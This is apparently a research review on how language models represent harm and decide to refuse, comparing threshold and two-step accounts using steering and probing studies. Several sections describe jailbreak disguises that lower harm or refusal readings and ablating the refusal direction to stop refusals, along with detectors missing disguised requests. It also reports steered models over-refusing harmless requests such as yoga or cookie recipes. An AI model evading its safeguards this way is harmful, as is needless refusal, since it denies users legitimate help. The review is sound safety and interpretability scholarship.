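# Refusal as a Threshold over Partly Activated Harmful Concepts

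## How language models represent harm and refuse requests

Large language models produce text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Developers who turn such a model into a chat assistant also train it to refuse requests for help with violence, fraud, weapons and similar harms while still answering everything else. Researchers find that the numbers the model computes while processing a request include a measure of how harmful the request is. This measure takes middling values as well as high and low ones, even though a refusal looks like a yes-or-no decision from outside.

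A model may refuse a request only when it recognises enough harm in it, and so answer dangerous requests in which it recognises less. Some measurements are consistent with this. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) scores requests by how far a model's internal state leans toward refusing, in standard deviations of a pool of 10,000 harmless requests. Harmful requests that the model answered scored +2.5 to +3.1, while those it refused scored +6.3 to +8.3. The answered requests scored higher than typical harmless ones, but mostly below +3.44, the level that only 1% of harmless requests exceeded.

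### Activations, directions and features

A language model consists of a stack of layers, a few dozen in most open models. For every token, the model carries a long list of numbers from layer to layer. Each layer computes an update from this list and adds it back. Attention provides part of the update by bringing in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network provides the rest by working on the token itself. Researchers call the list the residual stream, and its values at a given layer and token are an activation. An activation is a vector, a point in a space with thousands of dimensions.

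A direction in a model's activation space can represent a concept. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) describes an activation v as a weighted sum of directions, v = β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + ..., where each d is the direction for one concept and each β is how much of that concept is present. The directions are nearly perpendicular, so one strength β can change while the others barely change. This is an assumption, known as the linear representation hypothesis, which works well for many concepts but is not guaranteed to hold for all of them.

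The simplest way to find a concept's direction is to take the difference of means. A researcher runs the model on texts that contain the concept and on texts that lack it, averages the activations within each group, and subtracts the second average from the first. To measure the concept in a new text, the researcher projects the text's activation onto the direction by scaling the direction to length one, multiplying the two vectors entry by entry, and adding up the products. In two dimensions, an activation of (1, 2) and a direction of (0.6, 0.8) give a projection of 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2. Raw projections differ in scale between models and layers, so many papers convert them to standard units. *EmoRSS* (2026), for example, divides the projection by its standard deviation over regular requests.

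The harm reading is the projection of a model's activations onto a direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. The refusal reading is the projection onto a direction that separates requests the model refuses from those it answers. The two readings usually rise together because chat models refuse most requests that are plainly harmful. They can diverge when a model answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one (over-refusal). A harmful concept is partly activated when its reading is higher than for ordinary harmless requests but lower than for requests the model reliably refuses.

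A reading by itself only correlates with behaviour. To test whether a direction affects behaviour, researchers use steering. They add a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs and check whether the output changes.

Unlike difference of means, a sparse autoencoder does not require anyone to choose the concept beforehand. It is a small network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, and many of these features respond to one recognisable concept. Each feature has a strength, which is zero for most texts and varies across the rest. A feature for weapons might be inactive on a cake recipe, weakly active on a history of siege warfare and strongly active on a request for bomb-making instructions.

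Researchers can also steer a model along individual features. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, used dictionaries of about 16,000 to 131,000 features and looked for the smallest multiple of each feature that raised a model's refusal rate by ten percentage points. At one layer of the small open model Gemma-2-2B, 88 of 100 candidate features reached that increase within the tested range, at multiples from 2 to 10. Steering two refusal-related features by the same multiple can therefore change the refusal rate by quite different amounts.

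### The refusal direction

Most of this research starts from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave each model 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded activations at the tokens that follow the user's text. These tokens are part of the chat format and carry no content of their own, but the model processes them after the whole request and just before it replies. At each of these positions in every layer, the researchers took the difference between the mean activations for harmful and harmless instructions, which gave them a large set of candidate directions. They kept the candidate that most strongly controlled refusal on separate validation instructions while changing other behaviour little. They excluded the last fifth of the layers, where a direction might encode only the opening word of a refusal.

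The method worked in all 13 open chat models tested, which came from five model families and had 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Adding the direction at one layer made models refuse harmless instructions they normally follow. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. Removing the direction stopped the models from refusing harmful requests.

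What the direction represents is less clear. Arditi and colleagues named it for what it does, and they allow that it may represent "harm" or "danger" instead. Their method cannot distinguish these possibilities, because the models refuse nearly all of the harmful instructions and answer nearly all of the harmless ones, so the two groups differ in both harmfulness and the model's response. For validation and testing, the researchers also dropped harmful instructions that a model seemed more likely to answer than to refuse, and harmless ones that it seemed more likely to refuse. This filtering is a sensible way to find a clean direction, but it removes most of the borderline instructions, where a threshold would be visible.

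Later experiments confirm that adding a refusal direction causes refusal, but the size of the effect varies considerably. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), the increase in refusal was large in a Llama model, moderate in a Qwen model and smaller in a Gemma model. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) reports a gentler intervention, at only two token positions, that raised refusal of unaltered requests by 4 to 39 percentage points across eight models. Random directions of the same length changed refusal by at most two points, so the effect does not come from disturbing the model in general.

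### Refusal as a curve

The threshold idea can be written as a formula:

P(refuse) = 1/(1 + exp(-k(s - t)))

Here s is the reading for a request and t is the refusal threshold. When s equals t, the model is as likely to refuse as to answer. The probability of refusal approaches one as s rises above t and zero as s falls below it. The steepness, k, determines how quickly the probability changes.

Suppose the threshold is 2. With a steepness of 4, the model refuses a request with a reading of 1.4 about 8% of the time and a request with a reading of 3 about 98% of the time. This is close to a switch, and the model almost always answers the first request even though its reading is well above zero. With a steepness of 1, the refusal rates are about 35% and 73%, so the model still answers the stronger request more than a quarter of the time. Under a steep curve, there is therefore a band of readings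 where a harmful concept is partly activated but the model almost never refuses. Under a shallow curve, refusal is unreliable over a wide range of readings.

Lowering the threshold makes the model refuse more harmful requests but also increases over-refusal. At a steepness of 4, lowering t from 2 to 1 raises the chance of refusing the request at 1.4 from 8% to 83%, and the chance of refusing a harmless request at 0.8 from under 1% to about 31%. It does not change sensitivity, which is how well refusals separate harmful from harmless requests wherever the threshold lies. Steering involves the same tradeoff. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), which finds several refusal directions, reports that stronger steering along any of them increased refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, with the widest gap between the two at intermediate strengths.

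Theory gives a reason to expect this curve. The formula implies that the log-odds of refusal, log(P/(1 - P)), equal k(s - t), so they change linearly with the reading s. Bigelow and colleagues derive the same form for any concept that a model represents linearly. If a logistic classifier can read the concept from the activation, the log-odds that the model assigns to the concept rise linearly with its strength. Steering by m adds the same amount to those log-odds for every prompt. Pushing every request up by m along the direction therefore has the same effect as lowering the threshold t by m.

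They tested this on personas by asking a model, mainly Llama-3.1-8B, whether it would make statements typical of, for instance, a narcissist. They varied how many in-character examples the model saw first and how strongly they steered it. The fitted curves predicted held-out answer probabilities with an average correlation of 0.98. This strongly supports the shape of the curves, but the fit was to averages over many prompts and held only for moderate steering. Steering had no clear effect in one other model, Phi-4-mini, and they did not measure refusal.

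Other researchers have assumed the logistic curve. Psychometrics uses it to model test questions, with t as a question's difficulty and k as how well it distinguishes between test-takers. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) applies that model to language models that decline to answer political questions. *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (2025) treats the tendency to refuse as a logistic function of the gap between "alignment pressure" and the model's competence. These choices are convenient but are not evidence that refusal has a threshold, because an S-shaped curve will fit almost anything that rises from near zero to near one.

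The formula is a real claim about the mechanism only if we add that s alone determines the chance of refusal. Two requests with the same s must then be equally likely to be refused, whether they concern fraud or explosives, and the threshold t must not change with the surrounding conversation. Psychometricians routinely run a comparable check on tests, and *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) applies it to HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. If models from different developers have equal overall refusal ability but pass an item at different rates, something besides that ability is affecting the result.

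### How researchers count refusals

All of this depends on knowing when a model has refused. That is hard to judge, because a reply can decline and then explain everything anyway, or agree and then provide nothing useful.

The oldest way to detect refusals is a keyword search. Arditi and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any of twelve phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", and *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) still uses a list of ten. Keyword lists are easy to run and reproducible, but they flag some helpful replies as refusals and miss some real refusals. *sudoLLM* (2025) gives the example of a medical reply that begins "I am sorry to hear" and goes on to help, which a keyword search marks as a refusal. Missed refusals were the larger problem when Khan and colleagues checked 160 replies. An independent judge found 80 refusals, and the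 keyword counter found 46 of those, with one false alarm. Most of the refusals it missed were soft, such as a remark that the request perpetuates a stereotype, with no "I cannot".

*Refusal Steering* (2025) reports that recent Chinese models rarely use stock refusal phrases on politically sensitive topics and instead deflect, leave things out or recite the official position.

Arditi and colleagues also used a faster measure that doesn't require a full reply. They added up the probabilities that the model gives, at the start of its reply, to tokens that typically open its refusals. For the Gemma models they needed only one token, the "I" of "I cannot". This gives each request a graded score. The threshold formula makes the log-odds of this score linear in s, so the measure is useful for testing the formula. But it covers only the first word of the reply, so it treats a reply that opens willingly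 and then withholds the dangerous part as full compliance, and an apology followed by an outline of the harmful plan as a firm refusal. Arditi and colleagues show a reply of the second kind, which their keyword search also counted as a refusal.

The first word is an even poorer guide to refusal in reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they reply. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) had four such models respond to 1,946 harmful and borderline requests, with five chains of thought per request and five replies per chain. Outcomes varied much less once the chain was fixed. For some requests, one chain led to refusal every time and another to compliance every time. Refusal was therefore not yet settled at the end of the request, and a measure taken at that point can miss it. Yamaguchi and colleagues also found that the single refusal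 direction controlled refusal less reliably in these models than in the 2024 chat models.

Because of such problems, many researchers now use another language model to judge the replies. A judge can recognise a refusal in any wording, but it has to be told how to classify partial refusals, and the instructions differ. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts vague deflections and on-topic replies stripped of their actionable details as refusals, while *sudoLLM* counts any attempt to answer as an answer, so the two papers could classify the same cautious reply differently. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) has its judge distinguish direct from indirect refusals and then merges the two. *Risk and Refusal* (2026), which studies how models respond to people who disclose suicidal thoughts, preserves more of the difference by keeping explicit refusals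 separate from refusals of any kind.

*Measuring What Matters* (2025) lists small classifiers trained to detect refusals as another option. These differ from harm classifiers, which label a reply safe or unsafe. Harm classifiers can miss needless refusals, because a refusal to discuss yoga is as safe as a good answer about it. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) found that one harm classifier, Llama Guard 3, usually understated over-refusal in fine-tuned models compared with keyword matching.

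Graded scoring avoids some of this. Yamaguchi and colleagues used StrongREJECT, an evaluator that scores compliance from 0 to 1, based partly on how specific and convincing a reply is. Even then, an average of 0.5 may come from replies that are all half-helpful or from an even mix of full answers and flat refusals, so readers need the individual scores to tell which. If a model's replies become steadily less helpful as the harm reading rises, a yes-or-no count will still produce a curve with a jump at the counting rule's cutoff.

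### Three views of the mechanism

*Refusal Is More Than A Single Direction* (Mann, Caspary and colleagues) argues that a model refuses once a single measure of the harm it perceives in a request passes a threshold. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues) argues that models recognise harm and refuse in separate steps, with separate directions at different tokens, so a model can register a request as harmful and still answer it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) argues from a study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku that the model builds a general representation of harmful requests from many features for specific harms, and that refusal depends on how these features combine.

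## The view that refusal is a threshold on a single harm reading

On the simplest account of refusal, a chat model computes one number for how harmful a request is and refuses when that number passes a fixed level. This explains why a model refuses a harmless request that scores high and answers a dangerous one that scores low. The account also fits how developers build chat models. If a model can already tell harmful text from harmless text before safety training, that training only has to attach refusal to an existing measure. Mann and colleagues call this "piggybacking" and argue that it is easier for training to find than a separate representation of when to refuse. Their evidence, which they describe as limited, is that the harm directions of a base model and its chat version are similar in early layers and diverge later.

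Some of the best recent support for this view comes from *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, which found directions for 11 sets of requests. The sets covered crime and hate speech, as well as questions with missing information and tasks that a model cannot do. Most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means that two directions coincide and 0 means that they are perpendicular. Yet steering along any of the 11 had much the same effect on how often models refused, and the choice of direction mainly changed the wording of the refusals. However, when the safety direction was removed, models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the requests with missing information or impossible tasks. A single scale may therefore cover refusals on safety grounds, but probably not all refusals.

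### The harm direction in Gemma

Mann and colleagues make the most direct case for a threshold, in a 2025 project report that mainly covers Gemma-3-4B, a small open chat model from Google. They took harmful requests from the StrongREJECT collection and had another model, Grok 3, write harmless ones with a similar structure. They then placed both kinds inside each of two disguising texts, so that only the request varied within each text. Gemma refused 67% of the harmful requests in one text and 53% in the other. They could then compare harmless requests, harmful requests that the model answered, and harmful requests that it refused.

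To find the harm direction, they used Fisher's linear discriminant instead of a plain difference of means:

ψ ∝ S⁻¹(μ_harmful - μ_harmless)

Here each μ is a group's mean activation, and S measures how much requests vary within their own group. Multiplying by the inverse of S gives less weight to dimensions in which requests from the same group differ a lot. Suppose the two means differ by 2 in each of two dimensions, and the within-group variance is 4 in the first dimension and 1 in the second. The difference of means points along (2, 2), while Fisher's direction points along (0.5, 2).

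Along this direction, harmless requests had low readings, answered harmful requests had intermediate readings, and refused requests had the highest. The groups separated fairly clearly with one disguising text but overlapped with the other. Mann and colleagues also computed a "pure harm" direction, from harmless to answered harmful requests, and a refusal direction, from answered to refused harmful requests. Averaged over layers, the harm direction had a cosine similarity of 0.91 with the pure harm direction and 0.46 with the refusal direction. They conclude that harmfulness and refusal are distinct in the model, and that harmfulness triggers refusal.

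The cosines are weaker evidence than they look, because the harm direction already contains both of the directions in the comparison. If the model refuses a share p of the harmful requests, then

μ_harmful - μ_harmless = (μ_answered - μ_harmless) + p(μ_refused - μ_answered)

The first term on the right is the pure harm contrast, and the second is p times the refusal contrast. The arithmetic therefore gives the direction some resemblance to each contrast. It also accounts for some of the order of the groups, because the direction partly points from answered to refused requests, so refused requests will tend to score higher on it.

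This overlap could account for most of the gap between answered and refused requests. For a plain difference of means, cosines of 0.91 and 0.46 would make the pure harm and refusal directions nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of about 0.05. Roughly nine-tenths of the gap would then come from how the harm direction was constructed. This estimate is rough because Fisher's method reweights the dimensions and the published cosines are averages over layers. Projecting all three groups onto the pure harm direction would be a better test, but Mann and colleagues do not report that projection.

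Their histograms have a similar problem because the readings come from the last layer at the last token, from which the model computes the first word of its reply. A high reading there may partly reflect a refusal that is about to begin. Arditi and colleagues excluded late layers from their search for this reason.

The steering results are better evidence for the view. When Mann and colleagues pushed activations up along the harm direction, Gemma refused requests it had previously answered and cited potential harm. It even refused to explain how to bake cookies, saying this could be unethical or harmful. Very large pushes made it repeat words associated with harm. Pushing the other way stopped it from refusing harmful requests, though its replies were often incoherent or about something harmless. The direction therefore seems to affect both whether the model refuses and what it takes a request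 to be about, as we would expect if the direction represents perceived harm.

### The search for a tipping point

Mann and colleagues then looked for the push at which refusal begins. For each prompt, they started with one push that produced a refusal and one that did not, tried the midpoint, and kept halving the interval until it was about 0.0001 wide. In one example, the model gave a cookie recipe at a push of 2.70 and refused at 2.71. They never saw intermediate behaviour and concluded that the model switches abruptly. They suggest that the cause may be gated units in the network, which pass on a signal only once it exceeds some minimum.

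This conclusion doesn't follow, because a gradual rise in the probability of refusal can still produce an abrupt change in the reply. A language model outputs a probability for every possible next token, and under greedy decoding, the software running it always picks the most likely one. If the reply can open with either a refusal or an answer, the model refuses whenever the probability of refusal exceeds 50%. With a steepness of 1, a step from 2.70 to 2.71 across the threshold raises that probability from about 49.9% to 50.1%. With a steepness of 100, the same step raises it from about 38% to 62%. The reply flips from a recipe to a refusal in both cases, so we can't tell from the flip which curve produced it.

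The search would have found a sharp boundary whatever the shape of the curve, because Mann and colleagues gave every reply one of two labels. They do not state their decoding method, but greedy decoding seems likely. With random sampling, the same push could produce a refusal on one run and an answer on the next, so a boundary to four decimal places would mean little.

Theory also suggests that a smooth change can look sudden. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) prove for a simplified transformer that, in a fixed context, the probability of a concept follows a smooth S-shaped curve as steering along it grows stronger. They also sampled 32 replies from real language models to each of 12 prompts at every strength. The share of replies that showed the concept mostly followed the predicted curve, except where punctuation became the most likely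 next token. They note that a concept's probability can rise for a while before its tokens are common enough to appear in samples, so behaviour seems constant until it changes. Their concepts were traits and topics such as joy and medicine, so this is not direct evidence about refusal.

*The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured how much variation in refusal greedy decoding hides. On Llama 3.1 8B, a single reply matched the overall verdict from five random seeds 98.7% of the time under greedy decoding and 90.3% of the time at a temperature of 1, where the software samples tokens according to the model's probabilities. Some requests therefore have a real chance of being either refused or answered, although most seem to get the same outcome consistently. Showing that a particular mechanism is steep would require repeated sampling, or token probabilities, at many steering strengths.

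One of Mann and colleagues' own examples suggests that the model's output changes gradually before it suddenly starts to refuse. They asked Gemma to describe its mental state in five emojis while they pushed it further and further along the harm direction. The emojis went from mixed to uniformly miserable, and the model then wrote that it felt overwhelmed and anxious. It refused only after that, and the reason it gave was that it was an AI without mental states, not that the request was harmful.

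For this view, it matters more whether different requests flip at the same harm reading than how sharply each one flips. Mann and colleagues report in their main text that the push needed to cause a flip varied greatly between prompts. In an appendix, they say that every flip they tested occurred at a nearly constant harm reading. Both can be true, because a request that starts at a lower reading needs a larger push to reach the same level. A constant level would be the best evidence in the report for the view, since a threshold on a single reading requires one. But they give no figures for it, and elsewhere they write as if each prompt had its own tipping point.

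The study has other considerable limits, so it is more useful as a clear statement of the hypothesis than as a test of it. The largest model tested has 9 billion parameters, and the results on models other than Gemma-3-4B are described as consistent, without numbers. The study detected refusals by keyword, a method checked on 100 replies, and used only two disguising texts. It came out of a mentored research programme run by Arcadia Impact and has no known peer-reviewed version.

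### The Rejection Law

*AdaSteer* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a defence against disguised requests, provides a more quantitative version of the tipping-point result. Earlier steering defences add the same multiple of a refusal direction for every request, which can be too little for some harmful requests and too much for harmless ones. *AdaSteer* instead calculates the steering strength from each request's activations. Zhao, Guo and colleagues tested it on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B.

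Zhao, Guo and colleagues' main direction runs from the mean activation of harmful requests that the model answers to the mean of those it refuses, so the projection onto it measures refusal. They set zero at the average answered harmful request. They then steered answered harmful requests by varying amounts, recorded the amount that produced a refusal, and fitted a straight line. The amount of steering needed grew almost linearly with a request's distance from the refusing side, a relationship they call the Rejection Law.

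A fixed threshold predicts the law directly. If a request has a reading of s and the model refuses at t, a push of size m produces refusal once s + m reaches t. The push needed is therefore

m = t - s

With a threshold t of 2, a request at position s = 1 needs a push of 1, and a request at s = -3 needs a push of 5. The plot of push against s is a line with a slope of -1 that meets zero at the threshold. Zhao, Guo and colleagues measure the push as a multiple λ of the unscaled direction d and compute positions with the same d. Each unit of λ therefore raises the position by the squared length of d, so λ = (t - s)/|d|². The prediction is quite demanding, because the length of d determines the slope and every request should fall on the line. The comparison is only approximate for AdaSteer, which measures the position at one layer but steers at all of them.

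The published evidence cannot test this closely. The fits used 15 answered harmful requests for Llama, 13 for Qwen and 5 for Gemma, and the paper gives no measure of scatter around the lines. Zhao, Guo and colleagues then adjusted the lines by trying nearby values on validation requests, so the final values were chosen because they made the defence work well. The paper also lists larger pushes for kinds of disguised request that lie further from refusal, but AdaSteer calculated those pushes from the fitted line, so they are not independent evidence for it.

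Taken literally, the final lines also put the threshold in the wrong place. Llama's line, λ = -0.02s - 1.2, reaches zero at s = -60. If that were the threshold, Llama would refuse every request above it without steering. But the harmless requests Llama answers average -51 to -41, and the answered harmful requests that define the scale average zero. Gemma's line implies a threshold of 35, but the harmless requests Gemma answers average 37 to 54.

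AdaSteer uses a second direction to separate harmless from harmful requests among those the model answers, and it pushes the model towards compliance on requests that look harmless. The full method raised the average rate of refusing disguised harmful requests from 38% to 92% on Llama, 41% to 92% on Qwen and 30% to 86% on Gemma. When Zhao, Guo and colleagues removed the push towards compliance on Llama, this rate stayed at 92%, but the share of harmless test requests that the model answered fell from 98% to 74%. A refusal reading alone was therefore not enough to separate the two kinds of request. Defenders of the threshold view can reply that the model should apply its threshold to harm, and that the refusal direction measures something else.

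Even the full method may not separate harmful and harmless requests well. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) tested AdaSteer and three other steering defences on harmful requests that models had answered, and on harmless requests that shared their structure or key words. Steering could sharply increase refusals of the harmless requests while barely changing scores on a general knowledge test.

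The Rejection Law would also hold under several other mechanisms. A shallow curve gives the same line as a steep one, because Zhao, Guo and colleagues used greedy decoding, under which the flip comes at a probability of about 50% in either case. If refusal depends on a weighted sum of many specific harm features, a push can raise the sum past the threshold. If recognising harm and refusing are separate steps, the push may act on the second step and leave the model's estimate of harm unchanged. Very strong steering can also override the request, since Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, as steering grows, a transformer's output stops depending on the prompt. If anything besides s affects refusal, requests at the same position will need different pushes, so the scatter in those pushes would show whether refusal depends on a single reading.

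### What the view forbids

In the strict form of this view, a model has one harm reading and one threshold, and nothing else affects the chance of refusal. It would therefore be evidence against the view if refusal rates differed between requests or conversations with equal readings, by more than errors in measuring the reading could explain. Whether refusal rises steeply near the threshold is a separate question. Refusal could depend only on the reading and still become more likely gradually as the reading increases. The formula would then still include a threshold, but the model would not switch abruptly from answering to refusing.

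If the view is right, a model should also refuse any request whose harm reading stays well above the threshold. *HARC* (2026) reports an apparent counterexample, in which one kind of disguise left the harm reading high while the refusal reading fell, and the model answered. Disguises that lower the harm reading further should also succeed more often, at least until nearly all requests are below the threshold. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, found that effective disguises lowered the harm reading in most of the four models they studied, but saw no clear relation between the size of the drop and the rate of success.

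Finally, if the view is right, changing the harm reading alone should change refusal as much as changing the whole activation does. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, tested this on the open model OLMo-3 with 42 pairs of matched requests that call for opposite moral verdicts. The experiment copied parts of the activation from one request to its partner and measured how far the refusal reading moved. Copying 16 directions of moral content reproduced 66% of the whole activation's effect on the model's moral judgement but only 24% of its effect on refusal. Copying the harm direction alone reproduced 33% of the effect on refusal. OLMo-3's refusals thus seem to depend more on harm than on its wider moral knowledge, as the view predicts. But the harm direction leaves about two-thirds of the effect on refusal unexplained, though some of that gap may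 come from errors in estimating the direction.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the harm direction reproduced 59% of the effect on refusal, and the broader moral content reproduced 85%. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that Llama's refusals depend on more than harm, so a threshold on one harm reading might describe some models better than others.

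## The view that recognising harm and refusing are separate steps

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao and colleagues argue that a model may give a dangerous answer either because it misses the harm or because it recognises the harm but fails to turn that into a refusal. If the model refused whenever its internal signal of harm passed a threshold, only the first cause would be possible.

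### Two readings at two tokens

Zhao and colleagues compared the activation at the last token of the user's instruction with the activation at the last token of the template, the chat-format text that follows the instruction. They chose these positions because they had noticed that refusal depends partly on the template tokens. The model can draw on the whole instruction at both positions, so a difference between the two activations reflects what it computes at the template.

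They sorted undisguised instructions into four groups by whether the instruction was harmful and whether the model refused it. They used the harmful instructions that the model refused and the harmless ones that it answered as reference groups. For the harmful instructions that the model answered and the harmless ones that it refused, they measured which reference group the activations were closer to in each layer.

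At the last token of the instruction, answered harmful instructions tended to lie closer to the refused harmful ones, and refused harmless instructions closer to the answered harmless ones. At the last token of the template, both groups lay closer to the instructions that got the same response. Activations therefore seem to cluster by harm at the end of the instruction and by the model's response at the end of the template. Zhao and colleagues also checked neighbouring tokens, and the last token of the instruction was the only one where both groups clustered by harm in every model. This is a problem for Mann and colleagues' histograms, because they took their harm readings at the last token of the whole prompt.

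The switch alone does not refute the threshold view. As Zhao and colleagues point out, activations at the template might still cluster by harm if the model misjudges some instructions there. A threshold on that later, mistaken estimate would then explain the responses. The measure is also coarse. It counts an activation as harmful even if it is just past the midpoint between the two reference groups, so some answered instructions may have counted as harmful despite having lower harm readings than the refused ones.

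### The reply-inversion test

Zhao and colleagues took a harm direction from the last token of the instruction and a refusal direction from the last token of the template. Steering along either direction made Llama and Qwen models refuse harmless requests. Recognising harm and being inclined to refuse normally have the same effect on a reply, so this result does not show what each direction represents.

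The reply-inversion test makes them have opposite effects. It follows the user's request with a question: "Could this user prompt cause harm?" The model must answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A model that perceives harm should now give the agreeable answer, while a model inclined to refuse should say "No". The authors' slides illustrate the test with requests about making a cake and making a bomb:

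| Steering | Answer about the cake | Answer about the bomb |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | Certainly |
| Towards harm | Certainly | not shown |
| Away from harm | not shown | No |
| Towards refusal | No | No |

Steering towards harm changed the answer about the cake from "No" to "Certainly". A direction that only made the model more negative could not do this, so the harm direction seems to represent harm. The bomb request is a better test of the refusal direction than the cake request, because the model already answered "No" about the cake and the steering may have had no effect. If steering towards refusal increased perceived harm, "Certainly" should have become more likely for the bomb request, but the answer changed to "No".

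A reader of the online summary objected that answering "No" to a question is not refusing, because a model that refused would decline to answer at all. The reader suggested that the result might therefore undermine the claim that the refusal direction controls refusal. The authors replied that "refusal rate" in this test means the rate of "No" answers, because the prompt asks for one of two words. They said the direction's name describes its function, since steering along it produces words that convey refusal, and the context determines which ones. They expected that a model not limited to two answers would sometimes decline and sometimes give an answer like "No".

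On this reply, the refusal direction may represent negative replies in general, rather than a decision to withhold help. That would not weaken the result for the harm direction, which changed the answer the opposite way.

The two directions also have a cosine similarity of only around 0.1 in Llama-2. Adding a vector of length 1 along the harm direction therefore increases the projection onto the refusal direction by about 0.1, so most of the resulting refusals must come from later computation. But the angle depends on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, *HARC* found the two directions most closely aligned around layer 12 and clearly separate only in late layers. A single scale for harm and refusal may therefore describe the middle layers of that network better than the late ones.

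### Recognised harm that the model does not refuse

Zhao and colleagues used the harm reading to build a detector called Latent Guard. It compares the model's activation at the last token of an instruction with activations from harmful and harmless instructions, and labels the instruction according to which group it resembles. The label therefore doesn't depend on whether the model goes on to refuse. They tested Latent Guard and the harm classifier Llama Guard 3 on disguised requests that models had answered. For one kind of disguise on Qwen2, Latent Guard was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3.

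Every request in that comparison was harmful, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%. Zhao and colleagues therefore also tested harmless requests that models had refused, and report that Latent Guard was particularly effective on them. The harm reading also stayed largely unchanged when further training taught a model to accept harmful instructions, which is hard to explain if refusal follows directly from that reading. Other researchers have since built stronger detectors from internal activity, including one in *LLM Safety From Within* (2026) that outperformed leading open guard models with 250 times fewer trainable parameters.

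Latent Guard still missed a quarter of the disguised requests on Qwen2, and those it caught may have had lower harm readings than plain harmful requests. *HARC* examined the harm and refusal readings for three kinds of disguised request that models had answered. In a late layer of Llama-3.1-8B, one disguise left the harm reading high but lowered the refusal reading. Another lowered both to about the level of harmless requests. The third pushed the harm reading below that of harmless requests and, surprisingly, raised the refusal reading.

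A threshold on harm can explain why a model answered requests with low harm readings, but not why it answered those where the harm reading stayed high. The pattern is less clear in Qwen2.5-7B, where the two disguises that separated the readings in Llama left both readings at moderate to high levels. This could mean that harm was only partly activated.

*HARC* also measured both readings during the reply, using new directions taken from the first 32 tokens of replies. For the two disguises that had separated the readings, both readings rose to about the level of ordinary harmful requests, while the model kept producing the harmful answer. For the disguise that had lowered both, they rose only part of the way. The model thus appears to recognise harm in its answer too late to stop. However, the plots show each kind of request only at the token where its readings peaked, so the readings may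 not have stayed high.

In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) traced persisting signals of this kind to particular attention heads, the parallel units that make up each layer's attention. They mainly used Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. They compared how much each head contributed to the refusal reading when the model refused a harmful request and when it answered a disguised version of that request. Out of about 10,000 disguised requests, only 378 pairs from Llama-2 and 176 from Llama-3 met these conditions.

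About 20 heads in each model, mostly in early layers, contributed much less when the request was disguised. Suppressing these heads made the models answer most plain harmful requests, while suppressing random heads had little effect. Another 17 heads in Llama-3 and 19 in Llama-2, mostly in middle layers, contributed more when the request was disguised. A detector based on a wider set of such internal signals was much more accurate than the models' own refusals. For Gemma-2B, the detector's average F1 score, which balances missed harm against false alarms, was 0.85, compared with 0.47 for the refusals.

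Yin and colleagues describe the persisting signal as an internal representation of harmful meaning. Their measurements only partly support this, because they scored each head by what it adds to the refusal direction. When they traced contributions to individual tokens, the harmful request affected the suppressed and persisting heads about equally. The text added around the request caused the difference, lowering the suppressed heads' signal by about 1.5 standard deviations and raising the persisting heads' signal by about the same amount. The persisting heads may therefore be responding partly to suspicious framing.

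The persisting signal was also weaker for disguised harmful requests than for plain ones, with average activity across the middle-layer heads 28% lower in Llama-3 and 44% lower in Llama-2. These averages do not distinguish heads that push towards refusal from heads that push away from it, so they do not measure how strongly the models recognised harm. But they are consistent with the concept of harm being only partly activated for some of the requests the models answered.

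### From recognising harm to refusing

Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, looked for the step between recognising harm and refusing. They studied Sarvam-30B, which handles English and several Indian languages but refuses harmful requests less reliably in some than in others. It is a reasoning model with a mixture-of-experts design, so in most layers each token passes through only six of 128 specialised blocks.

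In the middle layers, the harm direction was nearly the same in every language. Its cosine similarity was about 0.90 between English and the Indian languages, and about 0.95 among the Indian languages. To find the change that accompanies refusal, Kompella and Mahajan compared activations for requests the model refused with those for requests it answered, at the point where it gives its verdict. This change was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction in every layer, with an absolute cosine of at most 0.10. Its length grew steadily from 2.2 in layer 4 to 81.7 in the last layer.

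The harm direction still had a strong effect on refusal. Adding it once, at layer 10, made refusal words about five times as likely when read from that layer, but the effect had disappeared by the last layer. Adding it at every token the model generated made the model refuse 65% of the harmful requests it had been answering, compared with about 13% for a random direction of the same length. It also made the model refuse 4% of harmless requests. Harm therefore seems to affect refusal through computation spread over many tokens, even though the harm and refusal directions barely overlap.

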